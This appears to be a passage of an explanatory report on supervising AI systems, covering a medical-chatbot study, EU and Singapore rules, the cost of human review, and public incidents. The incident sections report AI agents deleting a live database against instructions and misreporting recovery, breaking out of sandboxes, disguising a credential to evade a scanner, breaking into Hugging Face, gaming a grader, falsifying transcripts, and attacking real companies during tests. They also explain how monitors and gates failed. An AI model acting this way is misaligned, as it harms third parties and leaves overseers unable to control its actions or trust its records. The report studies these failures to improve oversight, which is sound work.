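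Vedadi and colleagues wrote 60 medical cases for actors to play. Each actor played the same case to g-AMIE, to a doctor with little experience of independent practice, and to either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write a note. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and independent doctors judged the results.

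| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A model graded the diagnoses against the known answers, and a single doctor judged whether each conversation contained individual advice. It isn't always clear what counts as individual advice. When three people labelled replies from earlier conversations, they agreed 80% of the time.

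The comparison probably underrates the clinicians. They usually see or hear their patients, and nobody had trained them to work by text while withholding advice, a restriction unfamiliar to doctors. In addition, all the authors worked for Google's parent company.

The doctors' reviews did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. Their edits made its diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. Their edits to the clinicians' notes improved diagnoses more often, in 12 cases for early-career doctors and ten for the other group. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add least when the AI system is better than they are. A good draft also has less room to improve, and the independent judges may have valued different things from the reviewers.

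The doctors' edits corrected invented details and improved the advice on follow-up care. But the independent judges thought that 43.3% of g-AMIE's messages had not received appropriate edits. The study is therefore better evidence that a doctor can take responsibility for this kind of work than that the doctor's review makes it more accurate. Sixty cases are also too few to show how often a doctor would prevent a rare, serious error, which may be the main reason to involve one.

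Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. That saving is modest, given that g-AMIE had already questioned the patient and drafted the advice. It was modest partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. Doctors spent slightly more time on them than on the clinicians' notes and often deleted the reasons g-AMIE gave for its diagnoses.

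Ten doctors helped design the review screen, which shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The conversation lets the doctor check the note. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who saw only the note could not have caught this. The reviewers also wanted a way to contact the patient directly, because sending a message or requesting another consultation didn't cover every case.

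Other medical chatbots involve people at different points. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate its replies within 15 minutes, which lets the doctor correct a mistake during the conversation but requires a doctor to be available throughout. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. This takes much less of their time than checking every reply would, but it depends on the system detecting which questions it can't answer.

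### A trial with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. The patients talked to it by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and their doctors received the transcript and a summary. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses and described them as matters to discuss with the doctor.

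A different doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient asked, became very distressed, or seemed at risk of harm. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The supervisors also spoke to each patient immediately afterwards to correct any errors, so the trial didn't test what would happen if nobody did. The arrangement can't save doctors much time, because one has to watch every conversation.

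Eight weeks later, the diagnosis in the patient's records was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Independent doctors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

The trial had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, and it excluded emergencies, mental health problems, patients known to be pregnant and anyone without a computer. It therefore gives only preliminary evidence of safety. It also didn't test g-AMIE's method of withholding advice.

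A randomised trial could give stronger evidence. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced one with the American healthcare company Included Health, subject to ethics approval (*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described it as ongoing.

### What the law requires

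The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, as well as some AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A coding assistant or the shop's refund agent would normally not count as high-risk.

The main rule is Article 14. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

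- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, two competent people must confirm it separately. If each caught 60% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. The two-person requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

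The article also sets no minimum for q. A provider could install a stop button and warn staff about automation bias without measuring how many errors the staff catch. One could argue that a system whose reviewers miss most errors isn't "effectively overseen", but the article gives no test for this.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that delays in technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also relaxes the general duty to train staff. Organisations must still take measures to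 help their staff understand AI well enough, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do.

Singapore has guidance specifically for AI agents in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have firms match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk (Simmons & Simmons, *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2026). Fintech News Singapore describes a companion framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person becomes involved and what the firm records about consequential decisions. The framework is offered as a possible approach, so it gives firms more freedom than the EU's binding rules.

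Neither account of the guidance gives a formula for choosing which actions to escalate. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests that banks consider the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether they can reverse the action and how uncertain the case is. The first three help to estimate L, and uncertainty is relevant to p. Pan would have a person review a large transfer to a new recipient but let an agent assemble documents within tight permissions. He also wants banks to collect evidence of where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay, which would let them estimate q.

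## What does supervision cost in time and money?

The rule for deciding when to ask a person treated the cost of a review as a single number, $3 in the refund example. A full account of supervision includes the computing that verifiers use, the time work spends waiting for a verdict, reviewers' wages, and the good work that checks wrongly block. Reducing one of these can increase another. For example, a verifier that uses less computing may send more false alarms to people, and a smaller review team makes everyone wait longer.

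### The four costs in practice

A single automatic check costs very little. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) lists early July prices of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and $0.20 and $1.25 for an earlier lightweight model. A check that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 therefore costs 6.5 cents with GPT-5.5 and about a quarter of a cent with the smaller model. Two minutes of work by an employee who costs $60 an hour costs $2. Computing becomes expensive when checks lead to much more work, as in Rajasekaran's harness, which cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent.

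Human review can cost far more than computing. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of a bank's AI customer service agent, and tokens only 20% to 25%. If that is right, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by about an eighth at most, while halving the oversight would cut them by more than a third. Pan, in The Business Times, cites the figure as a McKinsey finding, but the original article gives no sample or method. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as the staff who maintain the agent, and McKinsey notes that token costs are much higher in work such as writing code.

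Approval requests cause the longest delays when nobody is there to answer them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had needed his approval at 10:05, it would have done nothing until morning. Anthropic reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under manual approval, and OpenAI's gate also greatly reduced interruptions for Codex users. Longer runs save the user's time only if the work is good, and neither result measures the quality of the work.

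Vorwerck's article, a set of customer stories on Anthropic's own site, also gives a rare figure for blocked work. A team at the payroll company Gusto found that auto mode had denied at least one action in roughly 10% of the team's sessions. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the gate works without holding up legitimate work, but the team didn't report how many denied actions were harmless. A false alarm does little harm if the agent finds another route, but if the agent gives up, the company loses the whole value of the task.

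### The cost of an accepted task

These costs fit into one formula:

cost per accepted task = (g + v + d + s × h) / a

Here g is the cost of generating one attempt, v the cost of checking it automatically, and d the cost of the delay. A person reviews a share s of the attempts, at a cost of h each. The share of attempts accepted is a, so the system needs 1/a attempts on average for each accepted task. The formula accounts for wrongly blocked work through a, since every false alarm lowers a.

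Suppose the shop wants an agent to investigate disputed charges and draft decisions. It can use a cheap generator and have an employee spend four minutes reviewing each draft, or use an expensive generator and have her review about one draft in seven. All the figures are invented.

| | Cheap generator, heavy review | Costly generator, light review |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (g) | $0.10 | $1.50 |
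| Automatic checks (v) | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Delay (d) | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Share reviewed (s) | 100% | 15% |
| Cost of each review (h) | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total per attempt | $4.40 | $2.20 |
| Attempts accepted (a) | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per accepted task | $7.33 | $2.44 |

The expensive generator costs 15 times as much to run as the cheap one, but only a third as much per accepted task. With the other figures unchanged, the cheap generator would cost less per accepted task only if each review cost less than about 74 cents, or 44 seconds of the employee's time. Cheap generators therefore suit work that a person can check very quickly.

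False alarms noticeably increase costs. If a quarter of the cheap generator's rejected drafts were fine, accepting them would raise the acceptance rate, a, from 60% to 70% and lower the cost per accepted task to $6.29.

An accepted draft may still be wrong, and light review probably lets more errors through. If each undetected error costs the shop $100, the costly generator's advantage of $4.89 per task disappears once the share of wrong decisions is about five percentage points higher than under heavy review.

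The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Sah and colleagues' agents seldom recovered from a rejection, so a system like theirs would need more than 1/a attempts, or would hand many tasks to a person to finish.

### How many reviewers does a system need?

If r requests arrive each hour and each takes t hours to review, they create r × t hours of work every hour, enough to occupy r × t reviewers full-time. With fewer reviewers, the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

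If reviewers receive 100 requests an hour and each takes two minutes, the work requires 100 × 2/60, or about 3.3, reviewers. Three reviewers can handle only 90 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour day, 80 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 53 minutes.

Four reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour, but requests tend to arrive in bunches, so some still have to wait. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives an average wait of about two minutes with four reviewers and 24 seconds with five. With five, reviewers are idle more often, which raises the cost per request from $2.40 to $3 if each reviewer is paid $60 an hour.

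An automatic gate can reduce the number of requests that reach a person. Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro had begun building a gate in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the example, that would leave ten requests an hour. They would probably be the hard ones, so suppose each takes five minutes. One reviewer could handle them and would be busy 83% of the time, the same as each member of the team of four. The gate would save $180 an hour in wages, but the average wait would rise from two minutes to 25 because nobody else could take a request while the reviewer was busy.

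The same arithmetic can test staffing forecasts. Banking Dive, summarising a McKinsey report, describes a near future in which one bank employee supervises 20 to 30 agents. If each review takes two minutes, an employee who does nothing else can handle at most 30 requests an hour, or one from each of 30 agents.

In practice, a review queue doesn't grow forever, because the company eventually responds. It can hire reviewers, slow its agents down, review a smaller share of the work, or let reviewers spend less time on each item.

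### What happened when developers doubled their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is merged when its changes become part of the main program.) The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

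The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI accounted for only part of this rise. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that adopting and using the tools raised output by a factor of 1.46, and stricter methods gave smaller effects. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into more pieces.

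The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. With twice the load, reviewers probably could not have read everything as closely as before, though an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

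For the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review, the minimum time from first change to finish rose from 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more pull requests skipped this kind of review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also spent about 20% longer in human review than others of similar size by the same author.

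He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, so more of the extra work was wasted. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that automated review catches the problems people used to catch, because a security hole or code that is hard to maintain may not lead to a reversal for years. Each reversal also adds less to the share when there are more pull requests.

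At this company, computing costs rose much faster than output. Spending on Claude Code went from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Each pull request therefore cost about $19 in April, compared with less than $2 the previous July. Tokens had become a serious expense, although $19 still pays for only about 20 minutes of work by an employee who costs $60 an hour.

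### More code than releases

A pull request is only one step in making a product people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how far the gains from AI extend through that process. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

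Three kinds of tool together increased commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions they published, rose by only 30%. But these totals don't cover the same tools. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because such agents cannot release software themselves. The next table, which shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, gives a fairer comparison.

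| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2% | 35.9% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741.3% | 109.1% | 65.5% | 20.3% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight, a simplification for this example, the output of one stage is:

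output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Writing code faster therefore soon stops helping, and getting much more out of the stage requires increasing the human effort or making it more productive.

That effort includes review, but also testing software, deciding what it should do and preparing it for launch, and the study doesn't separate these. The release figures also cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, so they leave out anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four app marketplaces they examined. New apps became more common in most of them, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in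 any.

He and colleagues had no release records, so the doubling at their company is in pull requests, a middle step in this chain. If the pattern on GitHub also holds inside companies, the increase that reached customers was smaller than the increase in pull requests.

### Is verification becoming the scarce input?

Some economists expect the imbalance between producing and checking work, the r × t problem, to spread from software to the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it will limit how much of that work is worth anything. They note that a manager may be able to judge one agent's output well, but not the output of a hundred agents running at once.

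In the simplest version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Computing power here includes the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is right. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether the shop was right to close its warehouse. An experienced person can often judge sooner, so experience lowers the cost.

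A company can safely hand a task to an agent if automating it costs less than a person's wage and verifying the result costs less than the company is willing to pay. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap enough to automate but remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate many of these tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

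This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula for automation includes computing power and the one for verification doesn't, so automation necessarily outpaces verification as computers improve. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that help people check faster, but treat them as an investment that companies must choose to make. They also count a check that can run automatically, such as a software test, as execution instead of verification. Verification therefore needs human time partly by definition, and the open question is how much work still needs checking that no program or model can do.

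Catalini and colleagues object to having AI do the verifying because a model that checks another model shares its blind spots and creates false confidence. They represent this effect with a penalty much greater than one, but they assume its size rather than measure it. Kim and Goel's results support the idea that models share errors, but shared errors don't make automatic checking worse than the human checking it replaces. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

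The company that He and colleagues studied is a real example of this reply, though they did not write about it as one. It moved much of its review to AI and saw no rise in the share of reversed changes. Catalini would probably not find this reassuring. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini compares unverified work to a debt that builds up unseen and eventually comes due, and a count of reversals over a few months could easily miss it. The case shows that a company can get past the shortage of reviewers for a while, but it doesn't show what problems may follow.

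Part of that later cost may come from a shortage of good reviewers. In the model, people learn to verify work well by doing routine work, and they lose that skill over time if they stop. A company that gives all its routine work to agents saves on junior staff now but trains fewer people who could check the agents in ten years. Murray, drawing on research that Catalini and colleagues cite, reports that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This suggests that fewer people are being trained, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall or that verification has suffered. Catalini and colleagues suggest that companies pay for simulated practice to replace the lost experience. Without it, experienced reviewers may become scarce and expensive, which would raise h in the cost formula long after the company made its savings.

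## Where have supervised systems failed?

A shortage of good reviewers would weaken supervision slowly, but it can also fail suddenly, as it did in four incidents that became public between July 2025 and July 2026. These can be compared by which limit should have held, which check was missing or failed, when a person found out, and what the developer changed afterwards.

Incidents show which failures are possible but not how often they happen, because the public hears only about those that someone noticed and disclosed. When OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Both companies had also switched off safeguards that their customers normally get, to measure what the models could do without them.

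### A ban that no software enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

The limit on the agent was only an instruction in a conversation. The agent had direct access to the live data and no approval gate stopped the deletion, so Lemkin found out afterwards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which puts the limit in software. The agent was also wrong about recovery, and a supervisor who believed it might have given up on data she could get back.

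### An hour of trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure in which software did enforce a limit, but the model got past it. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. In an internal test, it worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the competition's rules, under which entrants submit results on GitHub.

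The sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so it should have prevented the model from posting its work in public. Earlier models had given up when they met the block, but this one kept trying for an hour, found a weakness and posted its work. The sandbox had seemed secure partly because no earlier model had tested it for long, so a developer can't assume that limits which held for one model will hold for the next.

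OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

After this and other failures, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access.

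### When each step looks acceptable

The argument for that monitor comes from another of the model's failures. While working on a problem that other systems had already solved, the model tried to recover their private solutions from the system that graded the work. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and explained, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

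The scanner could detect a forbidden item in a single action, but it could not connect a blocked attempt with the harmless-looking steps that followed. The same failure could happen in the shop, where an agent might change the email address on a customer's account, issue a $90 refund as store credit and send the credit code to the address now on file. Customer service staff do each of these things every day, and the refund is under the $100 limit, but the sequence looks like theft if the customer asked for none of them.

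An approval gate may not assess the combined effect of a series of actions, even if it can access the earlier ones. A sequence monitor checks what outcome the actions are leading to. OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

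Such a monitor can combine evidence that would be too weak to act on alone. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and certain steps, such as changing an email address, are twice as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. Each of these steps doubles the odds that the session is harmful:

odds after n steps = (1/999) × 2^n

After one such step, the chance of harm is 0.2%, which is far too low to justify blocking anything. After ten, it is 51%, but a check that considers each step separately never gets above 0.2%. This calculation treats the steps as independent evidence, which real steps seldom are, so the estimate would normally rise more slowly.

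But the early steps have already run by the time the pattern becomes clear. In the shop, the monitor might stop the credit code from going out, but the customer's email address would already be wrong. So sequence monitoring can't replace a gate in front of actions that are dangerous by themselves.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and missed only minor ones, but it gives no figures. One miss that OpenAI classed as minor was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues, without a good reason. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention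 in the several weeks since access returned. However, it had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and has since been tuning them to interrupt people less.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit security flaws.

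Each agent was supposed to work in its own sealed environment, with no direct internet access and no contact with the others. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave one another messages, which at first they could do without exploiting any flaws.

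*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

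Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 make up 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Instead of reporting failure, the agents looked for a way to make the automatic grader pass them. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. On either account, the test rewarded only success, so the agents had little reason to stop and report that a task was impossible.

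The agents also divided the work among themselves. One found working login details on the public internet and posted them on the board, where others could use them. Monitoring each agent separately would reveal only part of such a plan, so monitors also need to cover the places where agents can exchange information.

The more basic failure was that several checks were not running. OpenAI later applied Codex's auto-review gate to some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In another experiment, giving the model the instructions and harness of an ordinary OpenAI product made it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the test. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on employees' coding sessions and not on research tests. These results are preliminary and come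 from OpenAI, whose safeguards they support.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What people or security tools noticed | What happened next |
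|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody escalated the significance of this |
| 27 June | A tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline and closed the known flaws, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
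| 19 July | A tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The alarms on 27 June and 5 July worked, and people investigated both, but they didn't know the full extent of the problem. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered, although another team had noticed the message board in May. Each response was therefore reasonable only for a smaller problem than the one OpenAI had.

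Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. Investigators connected the agents to the intrusion only when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

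OpenAI has since removed the shared service from these environments, placed risky tests behind two independent layers of network isolation, and stopped all work with the model that drove most of the attack. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The new rule for handling alerts may matter more than sending them earlier, because an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. In June, the people on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

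### Can a reviewer trust the record?

Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards depends on an accurate log. The ExploitGym agents believed that the grader would read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what it had done. All were small, obvious tests of the falsification method, though the researchers could have missed subtler examples.

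OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The transcripts it gave the investigators contain altered records, which seem to contradict this claim unless they come from different logs. A supervisor needs a log that the agent cannot change, kept by software outside the agent's environment.

The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and the same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. They checked what they could by hand, but their AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own.

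### A sealed test that was open

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents that it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

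The models reached real systems without having to break out of anything. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database of live records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's security tools removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application.

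Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied on the test environment alone to contain the models. Nobody had confirmed before the tests that the environment was sealed, and no monitor was in place to stop runs in progress. For most tests, automated reviewers read only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

The models' instructions made things worse by falsely stating that the exercise was a simulation without internet access and by setting no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the first instruction still applies, while the second gives the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

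In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now believes the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless in pursuing the task.

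The research model had stopped by itself when it identified its target as real, and Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. But the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic tested whether its newer checks would have caught the incidents. One check, a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Auto mode's classifier never sees that reasoning, but Anthropic found that it would have blocked only two of the three main incidents. A new live monitor caught all three reliably, but Anthropic built it after the incidents, so this was a fairly easy test.

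That live monitor can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also requires testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. They must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

### Finding out months later

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards protects people only if somebody looks for harm and tells those affected. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not identify it until 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything, so they had no reason to change passwords or check what the models had taken until Anthropic contacted them.

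Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from one company's security tests with the usual safeguards off, so it is not a general failure rate. The search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with simple filters and had Claude review the 9.2 million that they flagged. This found no further incidents as serious as the four.

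Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' attack. OpenAI's disclosure, rather than an alarm at Anthropic, then prompted Anthropic to start looking two days later. If Hugging Face or OpenAI had kept quiet, the next discovery might have come much later or not at all. This is a practical argument for a duty to report, because a report can alert other developers as well as the victims.

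In a letter to Anthropic dated 2 September, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that it had not fully explained when staff must escalate an incident to leadership, or when the company must report one to the government and the people affected. He asked again whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and whose job it was to read them. Unless someone is responsible for reading logs, they can only help a company reconstruct harm it has discovered some other way.

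METR has called for independent investigations after such incidents that cover the causes in a model's training and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also sees value in narrower ones that establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation in which METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers, for safety reviews, the same access to internal systems as its employees. The outside investigation helped before it began, because while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, it found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

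## Will better models need less supervision?

A better model should need less supervision on tasks where its mistakes are harmless or a program can catch them. But developers tend to give a better model longer jobs and wider permissions, so it may do more harm in total even though it makes fewer mistakes.

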